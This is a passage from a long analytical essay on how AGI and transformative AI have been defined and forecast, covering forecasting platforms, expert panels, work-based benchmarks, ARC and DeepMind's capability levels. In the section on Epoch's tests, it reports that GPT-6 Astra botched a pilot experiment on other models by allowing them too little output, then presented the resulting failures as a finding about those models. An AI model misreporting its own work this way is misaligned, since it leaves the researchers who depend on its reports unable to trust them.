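The Decoder reported that the median for "weakly general" AI fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2026 a few years later. It then stopped falling. The median was 17 October 2027 in late October 2025, and Metaculus showed a date only six weeks sooner, 3 September 2027, in July 2026. Over the same period, the median for "general" AI moved from June 2033 to November 2030. Most of that shift came after March 2026, when Longterm Wiki recorded the median at September 2032. An awkward condition in the weaker question would explain why its median barely moved while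 forecasters came to expect the harder milestone sooner, although a date only a year away also has less room to move.

Some forecasters suspect that many people answer these questions without reading the criteria, and instead predict the arrival of whatever they personally call AGI. Others reply that regular Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's rules differ from its title. Another Metaculus forecast gives the doubters some support. In July 2026, the median time from weakly general AI to the first superintelligence was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030. That is ten months before the median date for a system that can pass some exams, pass as human and assemble a model car. Adding medians is a rough method, and fewer people had answered the superintelligence question, but the forecasters probably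 did not all have the same machines in mind.

### Letting Nick Bostrom decide

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They stopped on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

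The tournament's question about AGI depended on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. This avoids the Metaculus problem of obsolete tests, because a person can consider evidence that nobody foresaw. But it makes the forecast partly about how Bostrom uses the term. Two forecasters could agree about every future machine and still give different answers because one expects him to apply a stricter standard. Bostrom was born in 1973, so somebody else would almost certainly have to judge a system that appeared shortly before 2100.

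A separate question asked for the date of "advanced AI", with conditions very like those for general AI on Metaculus, except that the system had to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of building a car. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Institute, gives these medians:

| Forecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Date of "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
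| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |

On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. Superforecasters therefore expected a similar set of abilities, without the robotics, twenty years later than Metaculus users did. The two groups probably disagreed about timing and not just definitions, since both had detailed criteria. The 2016 survey had found an even larger difference under a single wording. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

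After the tournament, the Institute gave participants another survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070 and the median expert 25%. Both figures are lower than the tournament's forecasts for Bostrom's verdict by 2050, despite the twenty extra years. The new definition is more demanding, so a person could hold both forecasts without contradiction.

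Other answers in the follow-up survey were inconsistent. The survey defined "transformative AI" as growth of more than 15% in world output in a year, and the 23 AI experts gave it a median chance of 15% by 2070. They gave a 5% chance of such growth from any cause by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because the second event includes the first and has thirty more years to happen. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8% and 3%. The term "transformative AI" seems to have raised people's estimates even when they had the definition in front of them.

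In 2025 the Institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with the results and found that both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked a different group's predictions, made over a shorter period, for five tests related to AI research and found the median mostly accurate. Half of those forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. Their accuracy is some evidence that they understood the trend in test scores, but predicting HLMI also requires judging how those scores relate to it.

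Dates have moved earlier in surveys, on forecasting sites and in models based on computing power. The RAND review treats these as independent methods and finds their agreement reassuring. They are less independent than the review assumes, because teams in the 2022 tournament cited the Metaculus medians and the AI Impacts survey among their reasons. Some of the agreement may therefore come from forecasters reading one another.

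### A panel with dated questions

The Institute began a more regular exercise in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Many of the questions concern quantities that somebody will measure, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030. (The Institute had also brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to look for events that might change their minds.)

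The panel's early work included one less concrete question. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of panelists would say that each best matched reality. Its report first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. But a forecaster could be certain that progress would be moderate and still answer 23%, if they thought that 23% of their colleagues would call it rapid. Critics objected, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the Institute changed the wording.

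The panel's question about METR's time horizon is much easier to settle, because it doesn't require agreement on a definition of intelligence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts for the longest task that any system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which made the forecasts likely to prove too low.

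In the same survey, the Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question combines a written standard with the panel's judgment, which depends less on one person's habits of speech than Bostrom's does. However, a footnote in the summary blurs the standard by describing the system as one that outperforms "the top human performance".

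The median expert date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster date was 2047. Both dates assume that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' 50% date is the 62.5% point of their conditional forecast (50% divided by 80%). That point falls between their median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, probably in the late 2050s.

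Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts the panel's definition with the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of that report's nine predictions for the following year is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, but Lee points out that he didn't define AGI, so it is unclear what he will grade this one against. The gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore doesn't show how much Benaich and the panel disagree about what machines will be able to do.

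### Which gaps shrank

Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts have moved closer together. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI fourteen years later than experts did. In 2026, they expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. They also expected systems to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. The comparison is loose because the questions and some of the participants had changed.

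Answers from people who were asked the same question twice are better evidence. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, leaving it slightly further behind the experts. The public also expected AI to take until 2037 to complete the eight-hour tasks.

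People can still disagree about the answer when a question is precise. The RAND review found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The largest remaining gap may be over catastrophe. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. It contrasts these figures with a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things would go really badly, which could include outcomes far less severe than extinction.

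Wording alone probably does not explain the whole difference between 2% and 25%, but it can greatly change estimates of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not.

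## Definitions based on economic work, 2005 to 2026

The survey term HLMI compares machines with people at work, and Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar comparison in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs would have to do the jobs people do for a living. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces a sample of 22 jobs from his list, including computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor.

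Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably, so his test gives a score even if nobody agrees on a pass mark. At least eight of the 22 jobs in his test are mainly manual, so a program without a body could do at most 14, or 64%. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He answered that people do all of those jobs, and asked what else "human-level AI" could mean.

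*What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), leaned towards Nilsson's employment test as a working definition of AGI. MIRI noted that Nilsson had changed the test partway through his article. He first required programs to perform the jobs, but later required only that people be able to automate them, partly because many jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had. To test that capability, MIRI suggested a fixed list of jobs with a vocational exam for each. It acknowledged that probably no single person could pass them all, so a machine that did would be well above the level of any one human.

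The employment test suits economic risks better than it suits the standard argument about losing control. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) cited Nilsson's view that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid tasks. He warned of a "Turing Trap", in which wealth and power become concentrated and people without power have no way to improve their position. This could happen even if every machine did what its owner wanted.

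### Transformative AI

In 2016 Karnofsky was helping to decide what the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, should fund. He wanted a term for AI that would matter enormously, whether or not it resembled a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this left a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

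- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of total wages, or both.
- It could itself be the main cause of such a transition, for instance as a surveillance system or a weapon.

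Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The broad definition helped his case for funding work on AI risk because it allowed many routes to a huge effect. A system that only designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that older terms such as AGI had directed most concern to human-like or sufficiently general systems.

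Karnofsky's definitions may leave people unable to tell when transformative AI has arrived. The first requires that AI be credited with causing an industrial revolution. Historians might give that credit only decades later, so "transformative AI by 2036" might still be undecided in 2036. The second requires that AI be able to do most jobs as of 2016. This is easier to check, but Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI could be able to do most jobs without causing an industrial revolution if law or custom kept it out of them.

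Zach Stein-Perlman, who later worked on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, saw another problem with the word "precipitates". Suppose that the AI of 2025 would transform the world in ten years if progress stopped there, while the AI of 2026 would do it in one. The 2026 AI then precipitates the change, although the 2025 AI could have caused it. If the 2025 AI also counts as transformative, some forecasters already think that transformative AI exists, because they expect present systems to transform the economy eventually. He also objected that whether an AI counts as transformative depends on the world as well as on the AI. The definition of HLMI avoids that problem, but he thought HLMI would arrive after the events people should watch for. He suggested paying more attention to particular abilities and to the conditions for a catastrophe.

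The word "transformative" also has a much weaker everyday meaning. Open Philanthropy later published a note explaining that it meant something far larger than the usual sense of "transformative technology". Someone who calls AI transformative because it will change office work is not making Karnofsky's claim.

### Forecasting without defining intelligence

Defining AI by its effect allowed a new kind of forecast. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. She described a transformative effect as raising world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. She estimated how much computation the training might need by comparing it with biological processes.

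Cotra's lowest comparison was with one human childhood. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to mature, the total is 10^24 operations. Her highest comparison was with all the nervous systems in the course of evolution, which gave a total of about 10^41 operations. Other estimates, based on the size of a brain-like neural network and the amount of data it would need, fell between the two. Cotra weighted the estimates, projected the cost of computing and developers' budgets, and arrived at a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040.

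This approach assumes that enough computing, used with good methods, will produce the necessary abilities, but it doesn't require a measure of intelligence. The biological comparisons give a wide range of estimates for how much computing is enough. If the amount of computing people could afford grew tenfold every three years, it would take 51 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest. People can check some of the inputs, such as the price of chips, long before any transformation.

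The forecast also covers only the time until somebody can train the model. World output will not grow by 20% a year if regulators forbid the model's use, customers distrust it, or companies cannot build factories fast enough. Two forecasters could accept all of Cotra's computing estimates and still disagree by decades about when AI will become transformative in Karnofsky's first sense.

### The OpenAI Charter, phrase by phrase

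OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and made this definition part of the company's mission.

The phrase "highly autonomous" excludes machines that need an operator. Most Americans in 1800 worked on farms. Machinery now does nearly all of that work faster and more cheaply, but people still mostly drive the machines. The charter doesn't specify how long a system must work alone, or whether it may ask for approval. It is also unclear whether a system counts as autonomous if it could run a bank's loan department unaided but the bank requires an employee to sign every decision.

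"Outperform" could mean doing the work better, faster or more cheaply. An AI that drafts a slightly worse contract than a lawyer, but in a minute and for a dollar, outperforms the lawyer only on speed and cost. The human baseline is also uncertain, because an accountant who uses AI may do better than either the AI or an accountant without it.

**"Most economically valuable work"** depends on what is counted. Imagine an economy with 100 workers in four occupations, each made up of ten tasks. An AI outperforms people at the following:

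| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Tasks AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 20 | $150,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Administrator | 30 | $50,000 | 9 of 10 |
| Carer | 30 | $40,000 | 2 of 10 |
| Builder | 20 | $50,000 | 1 of 10 |

Taking "most" to mean more than half, and treating carers and builders as the physical workers, the verdicts are:

| What is counted | All work | Without physical work |
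|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 55%, yes | 95%, yes |
| Wages in jobs that AI can do completely | 45%, no | 67%, yes |
| Workers in jobs that AI can do completely | 20%, no | 40%, no |

The wage figure for all work also rises from 45% to 70% if partly automated jobs count in proportion to the tasks AI can do. Karnofsky's test has the same ambiguity because he allowed a majority of jobs "and/or" half of wages, though he said either was enough.

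Wages also change after automation. If competition from the AI pushes analysts' pay down to $50,000, their share of all wages falls from 45% to 21%. The AI's success therefore makes it appear further from AGI. Karnofsky avoided this problem by using the jobs of 2016, but the charter doesn't specify a year.

The definition of AGI affects what OpenAI has promised to do. In its charter, OpenAI says it is concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If another project that shares its values and concern for safety comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can estimate without deciding what counts as success. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft later made money depend on the same question.

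OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses different wording, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Altman (2026) restates OpenAI's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making economic value the goal of AI research, because doing so reduces complicated social and scientific questions to economic metrics. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, would not count. The objection is a good reason not to treat the charter's definition as a description of everything worth building, but the definition may still be useful for forecasting what will happen to jobs.

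### Tests built on paid work

In 2025 researchers began to test AI on samples of real work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and chose the five mainly digital occupations in each whose workers earn the most in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average.

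For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with an expert's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Human graders agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, so a small difference between two models' scores is weak evidence that one is better.

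*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's and whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Both tests count work as good as a professional's, and they appeared within weeks of each other, but their best scores differed by a factor of 19. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of work. GDPval mostly involves documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects need video, sound or three-dimensional design. The freelance projects also took people about 29 hours on average. A headline about how much "economically valuable work" AI can do could have used either score.

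Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the new runs gave the models over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client might. Some of the improvement therefore comes from this setup rather than from the models. An employer would care only about the combined result, but a forecaster extending the trend needs to separate the two, since the gain from better tools may be a one-off.

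The research group Epoch AI tried a smaller and more demanding test on its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one of its researchers gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed them all. The group then expanded the experiment. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average.

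A score of 65% doesn't mean a model can replace 65% of an employee. Staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work, and the missing items were often the hard ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

A new round in November 2026 included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether they reached "human level" on that task depends on whether the term means a contractor or an employee.

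Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why there were no passes. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this kind of chart-making in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them is useful for finding what remains difficult, but it can't measure how much of the job AI has already taken over.

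Another dispute concerns which work a test should sample. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that a test of the most capable models should cover the fields where those models are most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. It leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and criticizes GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. The best model scored 12% on GDPx at its release. GDPval's sample is better for estimating effects on office workers in general, while GDPx's is more relevant to step 2 of the standard risk argument, which requires AI that can do AI research. Step 2 requires little else, so a low average score across fields including law, finance and biology would not rule it out.

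All of these tests specify the task, and most include full instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what to do is often part of a job, and found that models did worse when they received less context. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a more direct test of whether a system can work out what to do. A judge would design several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback, and the system would have to do as well as a skilled person. This tests learning on the job, which Nilsson's list of occupations leaves out, but the result could depend heavily on which job the judge chose.

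### From ability to economic change

Sceptics in 2015 to 2017 mostly doubted that machines would become generally capable soon. As models improved, more of the debate was about how quickly they would change the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes between technical capability, practical use and social transformation, and attributes much apparent disagreement about AGI to people having different stages in mind.

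In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's largest effects would take decades. They distinguished between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products. New methods can appear within months, but adoption is slower because organisations have to change how they work, and regulators and customers have to trust the result. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

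Besides their argument about adoption, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments can test these claims about ability without waiting for the economy to change.

People who expect rapid automation think AI may avoid the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company, read its documents and use its software as a new employee would, without the company having to redesign anything. He expected many firms to put off the tedious work of integrating weaker AI, then adopt the drop-in worker quickly when it arrived. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within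 one to five years. The scenario *AI 2027* describes an even faster path.

Aschenbrenner's argument allows for slow adoption now and fast adoption later. It can be tested because he gave a date, expecting something like the drop-in worker by 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of "decades" is harder to refute soon, since even quick changes in a few occupations could be exceptions to a slow general trend.

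The two views differ most clearly about what happens after AI can do a job unaided. If models reach Epoch's employee standard and most research organisations still employ as many people for the same tasks ten years later, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about that kind of work. If those jobs mostly disappear within two years, they will have been wrong. Epoch's charts are a small example of quick adoption, but an organisation that studies AI is unusually likely to try it. For most of the work in these tests, models are not yet capable enough for the two views to predict different outcomes.

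Falling prices also make cost a less convincing explanation for delay. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, and that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But people can use AI often without handing over a job to it, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the working day that use covers.

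In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to improve rapidly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on automatically checkable work and on open-ended work, which fits Epoch's findings. A reader who took "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense could easily mistake their position for that of the people they are arguing with.

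### Does slow adoption mean low risk?

Slow adoption of AI is some evidence of limited ability, because firms have a reason to use a system that does good work cheaply. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can do most office work unaided. They expect slow adoption with 80% probability if it cannot and 40% if it can. Seeing slow adoption should then lower their estimate to 33%. In a heavily regulated field, they might expect slow adoption with 90% probability either way, so seeing it should not change their estimate.

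Adoption also affects some risks directly. AI can't cause mass unemployment unless employers use it, and it can misuse power stations only if it controls them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can make many accidents less likely by withholding authority from systems they don't yet trust. Slow adoption would also give governments more time to respond.

Other dangers need only one user or one laboratory. A criminal can use AI to break into computer networks before banks and hospitals adopt it. Recursive self-improvement could happen inside one company while most of the economy carries on as before. AI developers are among the keenest users of their own products, and Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". AI companies' own use of AI would barely affect national employment figures, since they employ a tiny share of the workforce.

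The RAND review recommends using different evidence for different decisions. Governments can adjust employment policy in response to job losses and changes in productivity, but should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do and whether that makes existing dangers worse. For recursive self-improvement, it suggests that laboratories track how far AI has automated their own research.

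## Definitions based on capability levels and test scores, 2019 to 2026

A test based on paid work shows whether an AI can do a job, but not which ability it lacks when it fails or how quickly it could learn. Researchers who wanted to know these things tried to define general intelligence by testing abilities directly.

### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. He turned his own definition, skill-acquisition efficiency, into a formula. Leaving out some weights, it is:

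intelligence = average over the tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is the practice it has had. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that practice. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, even though they are equally skilled. Nobody can calculate a system's exact intelligence this way, because Chollet's definition, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on the length of the shortest computer program that does a given task.

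He also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of an input grid and the matching output, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. A rule might be to keep the largest shape and delete the rest. The puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, such as counting and recognising objects. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret so that nobody could train a program on the answers.

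On ARC, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76%, or 88% with about 170 times as much computing. This was a real advance on unfamiliar puzzles, although o3 had been trained on many of the public ones. ARC controls what knowledge a puzzle requires but not how much training a system has had, so a score measures only part of what Chollet's definition describes.

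A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle, while o3 scored about 3%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%. ARC-AGI-3, released the next month, replaced the puzzles with small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a person new to the game. A system that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the marks for that level. This scoring is closer to Chollet's definition, though it still does not account for a system's earlier training. The leading models scored below 1% at launch, and GPT-6 Astra's later results became part of the argument about whether AGI had arrived.

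Chollet said in 2024 that passing ARC would not amount to AGI, and that AGI would be here when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Replacing a test once machines pass it is consistent with that criterion, though it can look like moving the threshold. Sceptics can cite each new ARC test as an example of such tasks. But nobody can show that no such tasks remain, so it is easier to use the criterion to refute a claim that AGI has arrived than to confirm one.

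Chollet's definition matters for risk mainly because a fast learner may acquire dangerous skills that nobody tested for before its release. But a slow learner can also be dangerous if its developers give it enough practice. For example, a program that has practised breaking into a million computer networks could do great harm while scoring poorly on Chollet's measure.

### DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues proposed their grid in 2023 partly so that people could talk about progress without having to agree on a single finish line. They compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

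- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Levels of AGI" classes a system as narrow at a given performance level if it reaches that level on one task or a small set of tasks, and as general if it does so on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper doesn't list the tasks but calls for a benchmark that researchers would keep extending, so two people who accept its levels can still put the same system on different ones.

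Morris and colleagues used a separate scale for autonomy, and attached examples of risks to each step.

| Role of the AI | Who does what | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A person controls the task and automates parts of it | People lose skills; industries are disrupted |
| Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person asks | Too much trust; targeted manipulation |
| Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | People treat the AI as human; rapid social change |
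| Expert | The AI leads and a person guides it | Mass job losses |
| Agent | The AI works alone | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to give a system. On this scale, part of Karnofsky's dispute with Yudkowsky about tools and agents therefore becomes an observable choice. A company could use a Virtuoso system only as a consultant, for example. Yudkowsky's objection that a powerful adviser might mislead its users would still apply, and the scale's row for consultants includes manipulation.

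The order in which a system gains its abilities also matters for safety. Morris and colleagues warned that strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that had not yet acquired strong ethical reasoning. A single rating of the system's overall level would not show that it had one ability without the other.

In April 2025 Google DeepMind used one of these levels to define the scope of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper covers systems up to "Exceptional AGI", a new name for the Virtuoso level. According to the paper, developers could plausibly build such a system by 2030. It concentrates on misuse, where a person directs the AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developers' wishes.

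Choosing that level affects which safety methods can work. An ordinary specialist can check much of the work of a system at the 50th percentile. At the 99th percentile, most specialists would be checking work better than their own, so the plan relies partly on AI systems to help people find mistakes. Specifying a level also lets critics ask whether those methods would work on a system at that level without first settling what AGI is.

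The plan also depends on progress being roughly continuous, so that developers can learn from each generation of systems before they face the next. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within weeks could accept the paper's whole account of Exceptional AGI and still reject the plan, because such systems might exist only briefly. The percentiles also don't measure how fast a system works or how many copies are running. A million copies of a system at the 99th percentile, each working ten times as fast as a person, pose a different problem from one copy working at human speed.

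OpenAI adopted a looser scale. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had described five levels to its staff: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems like a person with a doctorate, agents, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The list mixes what a system knows with how people use it, and sets no threshold for reaching each level. A system could reach the third level by acting alone for days and still reason too badly for the second. The fourth level is closest to step 2 of the standard risk argument, but helping with an invention is much easier than carrying out all of AI research.

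In 2026 Google DeepMind addressed some questions its grid had left open. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell and colleagues, divides cognition into ten abilities, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition. It proposes giving AI and a sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, then showing where the AI falls among the adults on each ability, which produces a profile with no single pass mark. The results don't translate directly into the grid's levels, because those compare AI with skilled adults rather than adults in general.

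### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most major IQ tests now draw on this theory. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and AGI requires all 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
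| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date, but they show what a profile adds to a total score. Over half of GPT-5's gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, while its score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a total of 100 was unlikely within a year of their October 2025 paper. They also described workarounds that hide a weakness, such as keeping a whole collection of documents in a model's working memory instead of having it learn from them. This takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to weeks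 of experience.

The paper defines tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available and reword questions that a developer may have used in training. But they have to use judgement, and two evaluators could give the same model different scores. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by some of the definition's co-authors, calls the definition a starting point for an "apples-to-apples debate" and doesn't claim that it captures what everyone else means by AGI.

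Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores, because a strength in one area can then make up for a complete lack of ability in another. He considers other kinds of average. The geometric mean of ten scores multiplies them together and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of their reciprocals, and punishes a low score even more. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and does worse on the tenth:

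| Score on the tenth ability | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The first system looks nearly complete by the ordinary average but worthless by the geometric mean. If its tenth score rises by one point, the geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%, so an examiner who finds slight evidence of memory could change the result drastically.

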